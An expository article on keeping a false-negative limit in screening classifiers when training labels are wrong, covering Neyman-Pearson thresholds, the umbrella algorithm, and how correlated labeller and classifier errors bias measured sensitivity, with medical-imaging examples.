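# Keeping a false-negative limit when training labels are wrong: classifiers, label noise and guarantees without a known noise process

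## Limits on missed cases, and labels that may be wrong

A screening classifier uses measurements of a person, such as a chest X-ray or a blood sample, to decide whether that person needs a slower and more expensive confirmatory test. It can pass a sick person as healthy or flag a healthy person as sick. Health programmes mostly regard missing a sick person as the worse error and set a limit on it in advance. The World Health Organization wants triage tests for tuberculosis (TB) to catch at least 90% of cases, according to *Head-to-head evaluation of host blood biomarkers for point-of-care TB triage*. The eye-screening software in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* ran at settings meant to catch 99% of cases, with 95% and 99.5% as alternatives. Missing a case is also the worse error for banks that screen payments for fraud.

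A programme that screens for TB by chest X-ray might be allowed to miss at most 5% of cases. Its developers train software on thousands of old X-rays, each labelled diseased or healthy by a human reader. They test the software against more labels of the same kind and find that it misses 4%. Whether the programme has kept its limit depends on how accurate the readers were, and readers can be quite inaccurate. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overall accuracy*, describe a community study in rural South Africa in which 99 people had laboratory-confirmed TB. Expert radiologists read 19 of their X-rays as normal. If those readings had been the only labels, software that classified all 19 people as healthy would have been marked correct each time.

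### The two error rates and the Neyman-Pearson problem

The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of truly diseased cases that the classifier marks as healthy. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly healthy cases that it marks as diseased. Medical papers often report sensitivity, which is one minus the FNR, and specificity, which is one minus the FPR, instead.

Most classifiers reach their decision in two stages. A trained model first gives each case a number, the score, and a cut-off, the threshold, then turns the number into a decision. If a high score points to disease, and the classifier flags every case with a score of at least $t$, then

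$$\mathrm{FNR}(t)=P(\text{score}<t \mid \text{diseased}),\qquad \mathrm{FPR}(t)=P(\text{score}\ge t\mid \text{healthy}).$$

Raising $t$ lowers the FPR and raises the FNR. Chen and colleagues describe a TB project in the Philippines where raising the threshold of an X-ray reading program from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the share of confirmatory tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, but also increased the estimated share of missed cases from 4.4% to 10.0%. By these estimates, a programme with a 5% limit on missed cases could have used a threshold of 0.5 but not 0.68. Both estimates of missed cases are rough because the project seldom tested people whom the software had passed.

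Neyman-Pearson classification turns this into an optimisation problem. The user fixes $\alpha$, the highest FNR allowed, and looks for the classifier $\phi$ that raises the fewest false alarms within that limit:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathrm{FPR}(\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{FNR}(\phi)\le\alpha .$$

*Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* states the problem in this form for ruling out low-risk patients. Many other papers code disease as class 0 and call a missed case a "type I error", so their type I error is the FNR. Some do the reverse, so comparing numbers between papers requires checking which coding each one uses.

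If the distributions of both classes were known, the Neyman-Pearson lemma would give the best rule. It flags a case when the likelihood of its measurements among the diseased, divided by their likelihood among the healthy, exceeds a cut-off chosen so that the FNR equals $\alpha$. Scott (2005), in *Performance measures for Neyman-Pearson classification*, points out that neither the problem nor its solution depends on how common the disease is. This is useful because training data often come from research hospitals, where sick people are far more common than in the population.

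The solution differs from the classifier with the fewest total errors. Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for healthy people and 2 for diseased people, and the two groups are equally large. A threshold of 1 gives the fewest total errors, missing 16% of the diseased and flagging 16% of the healthy. Reducing the FNR to 5% requires lowering the threshold to about 0.36, which raises the FPR to 36%.

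### Setting the threshold when the labels are right

In practice the developer doesn't know the distributions and has to set the threshold from a finite number of cases. The obvious method is to take some diseased cases and choose the highest threshold that misses no more than the permitted share of them. *Calibration-Aware Patient-Level Prediction of Source-Defined MSIMUT Status in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) did roughly this for a model that predicts a molecular subtype of colorectal cancer from tissue slides. The target was a sensitivity of at least 90%, and the chosen threshold missed 6 of the 65 patients with the subtype, or 9.2%.

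This apparent success depends on the sample, because another 65 patients would have produced a different threshold and so a different true FNR. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, from two bell curves like those above. They set each dataset's threshold in the obvious way, so that at most 5% of the observed cases in the protected class were misclassified. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5% for that class. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five portions of the data, did no better.

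Practice is often looser than this. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* examined nine studies of breast-cancer software. Four used the vendor's or the model's own threshold, three matched a human reader's specificity, and two tuned the threshold on the same data they used to evaluate it. In the pooled results, the software missed about 27% of cancers.

As a remedy, Tong and colleagues propose the umbrella algorithm, so named because it works on top of any method that produces a score. Besides $\alpha$, the user sets a tolerance $\delta$, the accepted probability that the procedure yields a classifier with an FNR above $\alpha$. The steps below assume that high scores point to disease.

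1. Split the diseased cases at random and put $n$ of them aside. The default is half.
2. Train the score on the remaining diseased cases and all the healthy ones.
3. Apply the score to the $n$ held-out cases and sort the results from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)}\le s_{(2)}\le\dots\le s_{(n)}$.
4. For each rank $r$, compute
$$v(r)=\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$
5. Take the largest $r$ for which $v(r)\le\delta$, and flag every new case whose score is at least $s_{(r)}$.

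For the proof, let $q$ be the score below which a share $\alpha$ of all diseased people fall. A threshold breaks the limit only if it is above $q$. The $r$-th lowest held-out score is above $q$ only if fewer than $r$ of the held-out cases scored below $q$. Each held-out case scores below $q$ with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, and $v(r)$ is the probability that this number is $r-1$ or less. Hence $v(r)$ bounds the violation rate, which is the share of repeated runs in which the true FNR exceeds $\alpha$. This bound holds regardless of the quality of the score, although a poor score leads to more false alarms.

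The same sum gives the obvious method a violation rate of 55% when it allows 25 misses among 500 diseased cases. The rate for the colorectal threshold would be 52% if the 65 patients had formed an independent held-out set. The umbrella algorithm with $\delta=0.05$ would have permitted 2 misses among those patients instead of 6.

A minimum sample size follows from the most cautious choice available, which is to put the threshold at the lowest held-out score. The limit then fails only if all $n$ cases scored above $q$, an event with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. If even that exceeds $\delta$, no rank will do. So the algorithm requires

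$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)} .$$

For $\alpha=\delta=0.05$ this gives 59 cases, because $0.95^{58}$ is 0.051, just too large, and $0.95^{59}$ is 0.048. A 1% limit at the same tolerance requires 299 cases, since $0.99^{298}$ is still slightly above 0.05. A 0.5% limit, like the strictest setting in the eye-screening study, would require 598. Only people with the disease count towards these numbers. Where 1% of the population has the disease, a programme has to screen and verify around 5,900 people to find 59 cases.

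The minimum is also an uncomfortable place to be, as the thresholds for $\alpha=\delta=0.05$ show:

| Held-out diseased cases | Rank of the threshold, from the lowest score | Held-out cases missed | Bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1st | 0 (0%) | 4.8% |
| 100 | 2nd | 1 (1.0%) | 3.7% |
| 500 | 17th | 16 (3.2%) | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 39th | 38 (3.8%) | 4.3% |

With 59 cases, a single patient with an unusually low score sets the threshold for everyone, which can cause a very large number of false alarms. With more cases, the threshold can move up towards the one that misses exactly 5%.

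Holding out cases also leaves fewer for training. *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) considers 50 diseased and 50 healthy cases with $\alpha=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$. The rule then requires holding out 45 diseased cases, which leaves five for training. In the paper's simulations of this setting, the umbrella algorithm had an average FPR of 61%. The paper's own method uses every case for both the score and the threshold. It had an FPR of 45%, but it assumes that both classes follow bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance. Without some such assumption the split is unavoidable, because if the held-out cases are also used to train the score, their scores are no longer independent and the binomial argument fails.

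Rare events make the shortage worse. Tong and colleagues analyse a dataset on state-led mass killings that has 60 onsets among 6,365 observations. An even split leaves 30 onsets for setting the threshold, and the tightest limit that 30 cases can support at $\delta=0.1$ is 7.4%.

The algorithm assumes that held-out cases are independent of the training and come from the same population as future cases. The limit then applies to that population as a whole but is not guaranteed within any part of it. In a Zambian study that Chen and colleagues cite, one fixed threshold missed 10% of TB cases among people without HIV and 18% among people with HIV.

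### Three meanings of "the limit holds"

The umbrella algorithm meets the limit $\alpha$ with high probability. At the actual sample size, at most a share $\delta$ of runs produce a classifier that exceeds it. Papers on Neyman-Pearson classification also use two weaker standards, and it is not always clear from their abstracts which standard applies.

A limit can hold on average, meaning that the FNR averaged over many repetitions of the whole procedure is no more than $\alpha$. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, calls this control in expectation, as opposed to control in probability. Suppose there are 99 held-out diseased cases and the scores have no ties. A threshold at the fifth-lowest score has an average FNR of exactly 5%, but the FNR is above 5% in 44% of runs. The umbrella algorithm would choose the second-lowest score, which gives an average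 FNR of 2% and an FNR above 5% in 3.9% of runs. Control in expectation requires fewer diseased cases, with 19 enough for a 5% limit, compared with 59 for control in probability. A company that refits its software at hundreds of hospitals might reasonably settle for control in expectation. Control in probability is what matters for a programme that fits one classifier and uses it for years, because the programme has only one run.

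Even average sensitivity can fall below its target when a developer fits the score and the threshold to the same data. Huang studied classifiers that apply a threshold to a weighted sum of biomarkers, where the weights and threshold are chosen together to maximise specificity at 95% sensitivity in the training sample. Their sensitivity on new cases was below 95% on average, because measuring sensitivity on the training data overestimates it. For this method, the bias shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$ as the sample size $n$ grows. Huang's correction estimates the bias by repeatedly splitting the data in half, then shifts the threshold to compensate.

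The weakest standard is the large-sample one, under which the FNR approaches a value within the limit as the data grow without bound. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) gives a guarantee of this type for noisy labels, with estimates that converge to the true quantities at the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$. Convergence to the ideal classifier is attractive because, in the long run, the classifier raises no more false alarms than the limit requires. But the ideal classifier's FNR normally equals the limit, so the FNRs of classifiers that scatter around it will fall both above and below the limit. Huang shows more generally that no classifier that converges to the ideal one can be certain to stay within the limit in a finite sample.

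Huang traces the problem to work by Greenhouse and Mantel in 1950. Learning theorists took it up under the Neyman-Pearson name in the early 2000s. Scott noted that their first bounds guaranteed only that the constrained error would be close to $\alpha$. The umbrella algorithm remains the general method for keeping that error at or below $\alpha$ with high probability, and recent work such as *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) extends the framework to classifiers that may decline to decide. Research on wrong labels developed separately and goes back to a 1988 model by Angluin and Laird, in which each label flips independently with a fixed probability. Yao, Rava and colleagues combined the two lines of research in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021), which adapts the umbrella algorithm to label errors with known bounds.

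### True labels, noisy labels and two ways to describe the errors

The umbrella algorithm depends on the $n$ held-out cases being diseased. In most datasets, the developer has $n$ cases that somebody labelled diseased. A case's true label is its real state, and its noisy label is the one on record, which may be wrong. Yao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both cite estimates that about 5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong, which is as large as the limit the programme in the example is trying to verify.

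One description of the errors starts from the truth and asks what label a case receives. This is the transition matrix. For two classes it has two free numbers: $a$, the probability that a diseased case gets the label "healthy", and $b$, the probability that a healthy case gets the label "diseased". Suppose that the X-ray readers miss one diseased person in five and wrongly call 2% of healthy people diseased:

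| | Labelled diseased | Labelled healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Truly diseased | 80% | $a$ = 20% |
| Truly healthy | $b$ = 2% | 98% |

The inverse description starts from the label and asks what is true. The label purity $m_0$ is the share of cases labelled diseased that truly are diseased, and the missed share $m_1$ is the share of cases labelled healthy that are truly diseased. Perfect labels have $m_0=1$ and $m_1=0$. Bayes' rule connects the two descriptions, given the share $\pi$ of people who are truly diseased:

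$$m_0=\frac{\pi(1-a)}{\pi(1-a)+(1-\pi)b},\qquad m_1=\frac{\pi a}{\pi a+(1-\pi)(1-b)} .$$

The need for $\pi$ is easy to overlook and has large effects. Here are the same readers at work on 10,000 people in a clinic where 10% have the disease, and on 10,000 people in a community where 1% do:

| | Clinic, 10% diseased | Community, 1% diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, labelled diseased | 800 | 80 |
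| Diseased, labelled healthy | 200 | 20 |
| Healthy, labelled diseased | 180 | 198 |
| Healthy, labelled healthy | 8,820 | 9,702 |
| Label purity $m_0$ | 800/980 = 81.6% | 80/278 = 28.8% |
| Missed share $m_1$ | 200/9,020 = 2.2% | 20/9,722 = 0.2% |

The readers are equally skilled in both places, and the transition matrix is the same, but most "diseased" labels are right in the clinic and wrong in the community. A transition matrix measured at one site can be used at another if the readers behave the same way at both. The pair $m_0$ and $m_1$ applies only to one dataset, but an auditor can estimate it directly by re-testing a random sample of the cases under each label. Methods in the literature require one description or the other, and a user who has the wrong one must also know $\pi$, or the share of cases labelled diseased, to convert it.

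Nearly all of these methods require the labels to be positively correlated with the true classes. This condition is $m_0>m_1$ in one notation and $a+b<1$ in the other, and the two are equivalent whenever both classes and both labels occur. The condition is weak enough that the community labels satisfy it even though fewer than a third of the "diseased" labels are right.

### Three kinds of label noise

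The harm that label errors do depends on which cases are mislabeled as well as on the error rate. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys the many models that researchers have used to describe which labels are wrong.

Under class-conditional noise, the probability of a wrong label depends only on the true class. A clerk who mixes up files at random produces errors of this sort, and so does a reader whose lapses have nothing to do with the image. The two rates may differ, and one of them may even exceed one half so long as $a+b<1$. The assumption is popular because it makes the mathematics tractable. If the features of truly diseased and truly healthy cases have distributions $P_D$ and $P_H$, then the cases labelled diseased have the distribution

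$$\tilde P_D=m_0P_D+(1-m_0)P_H,$$

and those labelled healthy have $\tilde P_H=m_1P_D+(1-m_1)P_H$. Each labelled group is a plain mixture of the true ones. Of 59 cases labelled diseased in the clinic above, about 11 would be healthy people, and they would look like any other healthy people. Yao and colleagues found that an umbrella algorithm run on such a mixture typically becomes too cautious.

Under instance-dependent noise, some cases within a class are more likely than others to get a wrong label. Diochnos gives the example of cases near the boundary between the classes, which look alike and are hard even for an expert to label. In one standard version, Massart noise, the probability of a wrong label can vary from case to case but must stay below a ceiling that is under one half. In another, Tsybakov noise, the probability can come arbitrarily close to one half, provided that cases where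 it does are rare enough.

This seems more realistic for medical images. The 19 of 99 South African patients whose X-rays looked normal to experts were presumably not a random subset, because their disease was hard to see. The mixture equations then fail, because diseased people labeled "healthy" differ systematically from those the readers caught. Software may well be less sensitive for the same patients. Chen and colleagues report that, at fixed thresholds, the sensitivity of X-ray software was 12 to 17 percentage points lower for TB patients with a negative sputum smear, a sign of fewer bacteria, than for those with a positive one.

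Diochnos calls random label errors that depend on the features "noisy at random", whereas an older and widely used taxonomy by Frénay and Verleysen calls them "noisy not at random". A paper that claims to handle noise at random may therefore cover or exclude label errors on subtle tumours, depending on which definition it uses.

Deliberate noise comes from someone who wants the classifier to fail, such as a fraudster who gets bad transactions recorded as good. In what Diochnos calls malicious classification noise, the adversary can change only labels selected at random, and chooses which of those to change. Diochnos reserves the word "poisoning" for a stronger adversary, who can make a limited number of changes but picks the cases. Such an adversary could target the cases that determine a threshold. With 59 held-out cases, the umbrella algorithm sets its threshold from only one, the case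 with the lowest score.

The amount of corruption a learner can tolerate depends heavily on what the adversary can change. If the cases to corrupt are picked at random and only their labels can change, a learner can still reach a low overall error at any corruption rate below one half, given enough data and a class of candidate rules that contains the true one. If the adversary can replace the whole case, including its features, Kearns and Li showed that no algorithm can guarantee an overall error below $\varepsilon$ once the corruption rate reaches $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is about 4.8% for an error of 5%.

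## Which way wrong labels move the false-negative rate

A developer who sets a threshold on cases labelled diseased controls the share of those cases that the classifier marks as healthy. This measured FNR may be higher or lower than the true one. If it is higher, the programme stays within its limit but raises more false alarms than necessary. If it is lower, the programme can break its limit even though the measured rate is within it. The direction of the error depends on which people the labeller gets wrong and whether the classifier tends to get the same people wrong, not on the number of wrong labels.

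### Healthy people labelled diseased

Under class-conditional noise, the cases labelled diseased are a mixture of typical diseased people, who make up a share $m_0$, and typical healthy people. The classifier passes a share FNR of the diseased part. It also passes a share $1-\mathrm{FPR}$ of the healthy part, which is the right decision, but anyone who compares it with the labels will count these people as missed cases. Adding the two gives

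$$\widetilde{\mathrm{FNR}}=m_0\,\mathrm{FNR}+(1-m_0)(1-\mathrm{FPR}),$$

where the tilde marks the rate measured on noisy labels. Subtracting the true FNR from both sides leaves

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{FNR}}-\mathrm{FNR}=(1-m_0)(1-\mathrm{FNR}-\mathrm{FPR}).$$

If the group includes some healthy people, the right-hand side is positive whenever the FNR and the FPR add up to less than 1. Any classifier that flags diseased people more often than healthy people meets this condition. A classifier that flagged 30% of people at random would not, because its FPR of 30% and FNR of 70% add up to exactly 1. When the condition holds, the measured FNR is higher than the true FNR, so a threshold that brings the measured FNR down to $\alpha$ brings the true FNR below $\alpha$.

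Yao and colleagues prove this for the umbrella algorithm. When the algorithm is run on noisy labels, it keeps the measured FNR within $\alpha$ in all but a share $\delta$ of runs, and the true FNR is lower by the gap above. The proof assumes that the probability of the score being better than chance at every threshold approaches 1 as the training data grow. A developer doesn't need true labels to check whether the score is better than chance, because under class-conditional noise with $m_0>m_1$, a classifier flags cases labelled "diseased" more often than cases labelled "healthy" exactly when it flags truly diseased cases more often than truly healthy ones.

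The gap is widest for good classifiers. A perfect one has a measured FNR of $1-m_0$, because it classifies every healthy person in the group as healthy. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* for labels that a language model extracts from radiology reports. In one setting, 10% of people were diseased, and all of them were labelled diseased, along with 10% of healthy people. Perfect diagnostic software then appeared to have a sensitivity of about 53%.

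The identity also puts a floor under the FPR. Keeping the measured FNR at or below $\alpha$ requires

$$\mathrm{FPR}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\alpha}{1-m_0},$$

however good the classifier is. The X-ray readers in the previous section produced a label purity of 81.6% in the clinic and 28.8% in the community. With a 5% limit, a threshold set on their labels would have to flag at least 73% of healthy people in the clinic and 93% in the community, where screening would save almost no confirmatory tests.

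### A worked example

Yao and colleagues illustrate the effect with normally distributed scores that have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for diseased people and 2 for healthy people. This reverses the example in the previous section, so low scores now indicate disease and the classifier labels everyone above the threshold as healthy. The label purity is 85% and the false-negative limit is 5%.

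| | Threshold set on true labels (1.645) | Threshold set on noisy labels (2.52) |
|---|---|---|
| FNR measured on noisy labels | 13.8% | 5.0% |
| True FNR | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| FPR | 36% | 70% |

At the threshold of 2.52, 4.5 of the 5 percentage points of measured FNR come from healthy people who are mislabeled as positive and whom the classifier correctly calls negative. Removing enough of these apparent misses requires moving the threshold so far that the FPR nearly doubles.

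The same happened with real features. Yao and colleagues used 4,601 emails and limited the rate at which the spam filter rejected legitimate ones. They corrupted the training labels so that 5% of the emails labelled legitimate were spam, and set both the limit and the tolerance at 10%. Across 1,000 runs, the ordinary umbrella algorithm never exceeded the limit with three of the four training methods, and exceeded it in 0.4% of runs with the fourth. With penalised logistic regression, the algorithm let through 27% of spam, compared with 21% for a version given the noise rates.

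### Cases missed at random

The missed share $m_1$ does not appear in the identity. Diseased people labeled "healthy" drop out of the group on which the developer measures the FNR. If they drop out at random, the rest are still a fair sample of the diseased, and the measured FNR is unbiased.

In a hypothetical example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015), a new test detects 80% of typhoid cases. Blood culture, the usual reference test, finds only about half of cases but gives no false positives. If culture misses patients at random, the new test will also detect 80% of the culture-positive patients, so its measured FNR will be 20%, which is correct even though about half of the people with typhoid have the wrong label.

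Even if culture misses cases at random, a developer who needs 59 labelled cases to set a threshold must find a population with about 118 true cases. The measured FPR is also too high, because every case that the new test catches and culture misses counts as a false positive. If 20% of the patients have typhoid and the new test has a true FPR of 10%, the measured FPR is about 18%.

Storey and colleagues' example gives a very different result if the new test and blood culture tend to detect the same patients, as they might if they relied on related biomarkers. With a correlation of 0.4 between their results among diseased patients, the new test detects 96% of culture-positive patients, so its measured FNR is 4%, although its true FNR is still 20%.

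### When the labeller and the classifier miss the same cases

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with a disease, the disease is obvious on an X-ray in 800 and subtle in 200. The labeller finds all the obvious cases but misses 160 of the subtle ones, and never calls a healthy person diseased. The classifier catches 98% of obvious cases and 60% of subtle ones.

| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
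| True cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Cases labelled diseased | 800 | 40 | 840 |
| Classifier's misses among cases labelled diseased | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Classifier's misses among all true cases | 16 | 80 | 96 |

The measured FNR is 32/840, or 3.8%, but the true FNR is 9.6%. A programme with a 5% limit misses almost twice as many cases as it allows, while appearing to have room to raise the threshold.

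The bias arises because the classifier and the labeller both miss subtle cases more often than obvious ones. The classifier doesn't have to copy the labeller for this to happen. In the example, it is just as likely to miss a subtle case that the labeller found as one that the labeller missed.

A test set from the same labeller cannot reveal the problem. About 95% of its "diseased" cases will be obvious ones, compared with 80% in reality, so the classifier will again seem to miss 3.8%. A larger test set will only make that figure more precise. The classifier also misses 64 of the 160 cases that the labeller missed, and these count as healthy people whom it passed correctly. It catches the other 96, but these count as false alarms, so a developer who tries to reduce false alarms may make the classifier miss them too.

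*The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the training and validation data contained the same systematic label errors, and models still appeared to perform well with up to 25% of the labels wrong. Exposing such errors requires labels from a source that misses different cases, such as a laboratory test or several years of follow-up.

### Combining the two effects

Most labellers make both kinds of error, and a single equation covers them. Let $a$ be the share of diseased people whom the labeller calls healthy. Let $f_{\text{found}}$ be the classifier's miss rate among the diseased people whom the labeller found, and $f_{\text{missed}}$ its miss rate among those whom the labeller missed. Finally, let $g$ be the share of wrongly labelled healthy people whom the classifier flags. Then

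$$\widetilde{\mathrm{FNR}}-\mathrm{FNR}=(1-m_0)(1-g-f_{\text{found}})\;-\;a\,(f_{\text{missed}}-f_{\text{found}}).$$

The limit is safe as long as this difference is not negative. Under class-conditional noise, $f_{\text{missed}}$ and $f_{\text{found}}$ are equal and $g$ is the ordinary FPR, which recovers the earlier identity. In the example of obvious and subtle cases, $m_0$ is 1, so nothing offsets the shared misses, which lower the measured FNR by $0.16\times(40\%-3.8\%)$, or 5.8 percentage points.

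Suppose the labeller in that example also calls 90 healthy people diseased, and the classifier has an overall FPR of 10%. If these 90 look like other healthy people, the classifier classifies 81 of them as healthy, and the measured FNR becomes 113/930, or 12.2%, which is above the true 9.6%. But if the labeller called them diseased because old scars make their X-rays look abnormal, the classifier may make the same mistake. If it flags 81 of them, the measured FNR is 41/930, or 4.4%, and the programme again appears to be within its limit. False "diseased" labels therefore provide a safety margin only if the people who receive them look healthy to the classifier.

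It follows that knowing how often the labeller and the classifier are wrong is not enough to tell which way the bias goes. One of Chavoshi and colleagues' examples has a disease prevalence of 30%, labels with 90% sensitivity and specificity, and software with 80% of each. If the errors are independent, the software's measured sensitivity is 68%. Depending on how the errors overlap, it can be anything from 62% to 91%. (Chavoshi and colleagues print 81.6% as the upper end, but that figure divides by the number of people the software flagged instead of the number labelled diseased.)

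Medical statisticians have long known about this problem. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) notes that dependent errors can bias apparent performance in either direction. Standard corrections don't help much because they assume the errors are independent. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several of them on simulated data with dependent errors, and all performed poorly.

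### Evidence that misses are shared

The largest body of evidence comes from breast screening. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, applied commercial software to about a million examinations from the Norwegian national programme, where two radiologists read each one. The readers' work led to the diagnosis of 5,977 cancers. Another 1,812 were interval cancers, which mostly came to light within two years of a negative screening result. The software ranks examinations by suspicion, and the programme can choose what share of them it passes without a human reader:

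| Share of examinations passed | Share of reader-found cancers passed | Share of interval cancers passed | Share of all cancers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 18.9% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 1.8% | 34.5% | 9.4% |
| 80% | 3.4% | 46.3% | 13.3% |
| 90% | 7.1% | 61.6% | 19.8% |

If a programme with a 5% limit used only the reader-found cancers as labels, it could let the software pass 80% of examinations. If it also counted the interval cancers, it could choose only the 50% setting. The readers' "diseased" labels are nearly all correct because they rest on a diagnosis after recall, so there are almost no false "diseased" labels to offset the cancers the readers missed.

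These figures overstate the problem, since some interval cancers were not visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs in 31%. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, reviewers classified 17% of 46 interval cancers as clear misses and 41% as truly negative at screening. The rest showed minimal signs.

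If 31% of the Norwegian interval cancers were visible, the 80% setting would exceed a 5% false-negative limit once the software passed more than about 23% of the visible ones. It passed 46% of all interval cancers, but presumably a smaller share of the visible ones. So the direction of the bias seems clear, but we don't know its size.

A much smaller mammography study is consistent with this. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, which covers patients with previous breast surgery or biopsy clips, the software failed to locate 15 of 18 interval cancers.

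*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) found no clear sign of shared errors in a study of knee X-rays. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees regraded 50 images from a public repository. Of the 25 images labelled healthy, the panel judged 5 diseased and 14 indeterminate. Of the 25 labelled diseased, it judged none healthy and 9 indeterminate.

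A model trained on the repository's labels missed 2 of the 5 diseased images that the repository had labelled healthy, and 4 of the 16 that both the repository and the panel called diseased. There are too few images to show whether the two miss rates differ. The researchers had also selected the images to contain a fixed number of model errors, and the panel members often disagreed.

Language models now write many training labels, and different models often make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Using a different type of model may not help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026),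 language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper type of judge.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, studied a classifier trained on labels from a language model. A second language model disputed 37 of the 1,065 test labels. The classifier disagreed with the label on 39.9% of the disputed items and 12.2% of the others. This shows that the classifier and the labellers have trouble with the same items, but not that they make the same mistakes, because a classifier that disagrees with a wrong label may be right. The texts were synthetic, and no human checked the labels.

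### Does label noise raise false negatives?

Ignoring label noise can leave the false-negative rate (FNR) below its limit, although papers on label noise often say or imply that it pushes the rate above. Zhang and colleagues write that ignoring noise leads to "systematic violations" of error limits, but in their own two-class simulations the uncorrected method was too cautious throughout. Its average true FNR never exceeded 1.9% with a 5% limit, or 5.9% with a 10% limit. They did find a violation in a three-class simulation, where caution about one class can come at the expense of another.

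The claim is correct for classifiers with a fixed cut-off, even under class-conditional noise. In the example of the two bell curves, with equal numbers of diseased and healthy people, suppose a model is trained on labels from X-ray readers who miss one diseased person in five and wrongly call 2% of healthy people diseased. If a person's true probability of disease is $p$, then with unlimited data the model learns the probability of a "diseased" label, which is $0.02+0.78p$. This reaches one half only when $p$ is about 0.62, so a classifier that flags everyone above one half misses 22% of diseased people, compared with 16% if the labels had been right. Resetting the cut-off on held-out cases labelled diseased removes this effect, because the order of the scores is still correct.

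If a threshold is set on held-out cases and the labeller's errors are unrelated to the features within each true class, the proof by Yao and colleagues applies, and the noise causes extra false alarms rather than extra missed cases. If the labeller overlooks the cases that the classifier also finds hard, the proof no longer applies and the false-negative limit may fail. Yao and colleagues leave noise that depends on the features to future work. Subtle disease is a common reason for wrong labels in medical imaging, so a developer in that field shouldn't assume the limit holds without checking some of the "healthy" labels.

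A limit can also fail under class-conditional noise if the developer tries to correct for the noise and gets it wrong:

- **Overcorrection.** Assuming more noise than there is moves the threshold too far, and in one simulation by Yao and colleagues this raised the violation rate to 46% against a tolerance of 10%.
- **Fitted probabilities of the wrong form.** When the data had heavier tails than the model allowed for, the method of Zhang and colleagues, which estimates the noise and the classifier together, had an average FNR of about 6% with a 5% limit.
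- **The wrong objective.** T-revision, a training method that corrects for label noise but aims for few errors overall, exceeded a 10% limit in 62% to 71% of runs when Yao and colleagues tested it.

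## Checking the labels and setting the limit on verified cases

A developer can find out what kinds of errors a dataset contains by checking some of its labels against a better source. An expert can re-read the images, several readers can label them independently, a laboratory can examine tissue or sputum, or the developer can wait and see who falls ill. These checks find different errors. A second radiologist may notice a tumour that the first overlooked, but not one that the image doesn't show. A biopsy is nearly conclusive, but doctors biopsy people they already suspect are ill, so biopsies give little information about people labelled healthy.

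How cases are chosen also determines which error rates an audit measures. Re-testing a random sample of people with each recorded label gives $m_0$ and $m_1$, whereas a sample with fixed numbers of truly diseased and truly healthy people gives the transition matrix.

### Chest X-ray labels taken from reports

Most public collections of chest X-rays take their labels from software that reads the radiologist's written report. One such program, CheXpert, labelled a collection of 224,316 X-rays that is also called CheXpert. Radiologists labelled the collection's 500 test studies from the images alone, so its training and test labels come from different sources (*VisualCheXbert*, 2021).

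*When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues, 2026) audited labels that CheXpert and a similar program had given to another large collection, MIMIC-CXR. Radiologists re-read 2,160 studies, of which 1,080 showed cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The software had labelled only 14 of those 1,080 as positive. In the other 1,066, the written report denied the finding in 55 and did not mention it in 1,011. The researchers suggest that hospital radiologists concentrate on the urgent question and may not mention a stable, long-standing condition.

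In this sample, 14 of the 16 positive labels were right, a purity of 87.5%. That figure applies only when half the people in the sample have the condition. If 10% of patients had enlarged hearts and the software made errors at the same rates, the purity would be about 44%, and the missed share would fall from about 50% to 10%. The purity estimate is rough because it depends on only two false positives. The audit also does not show whether radiologists omit mild enlargement more often than severe enlargement. If they do, a classifier is likely to miss the same patients.

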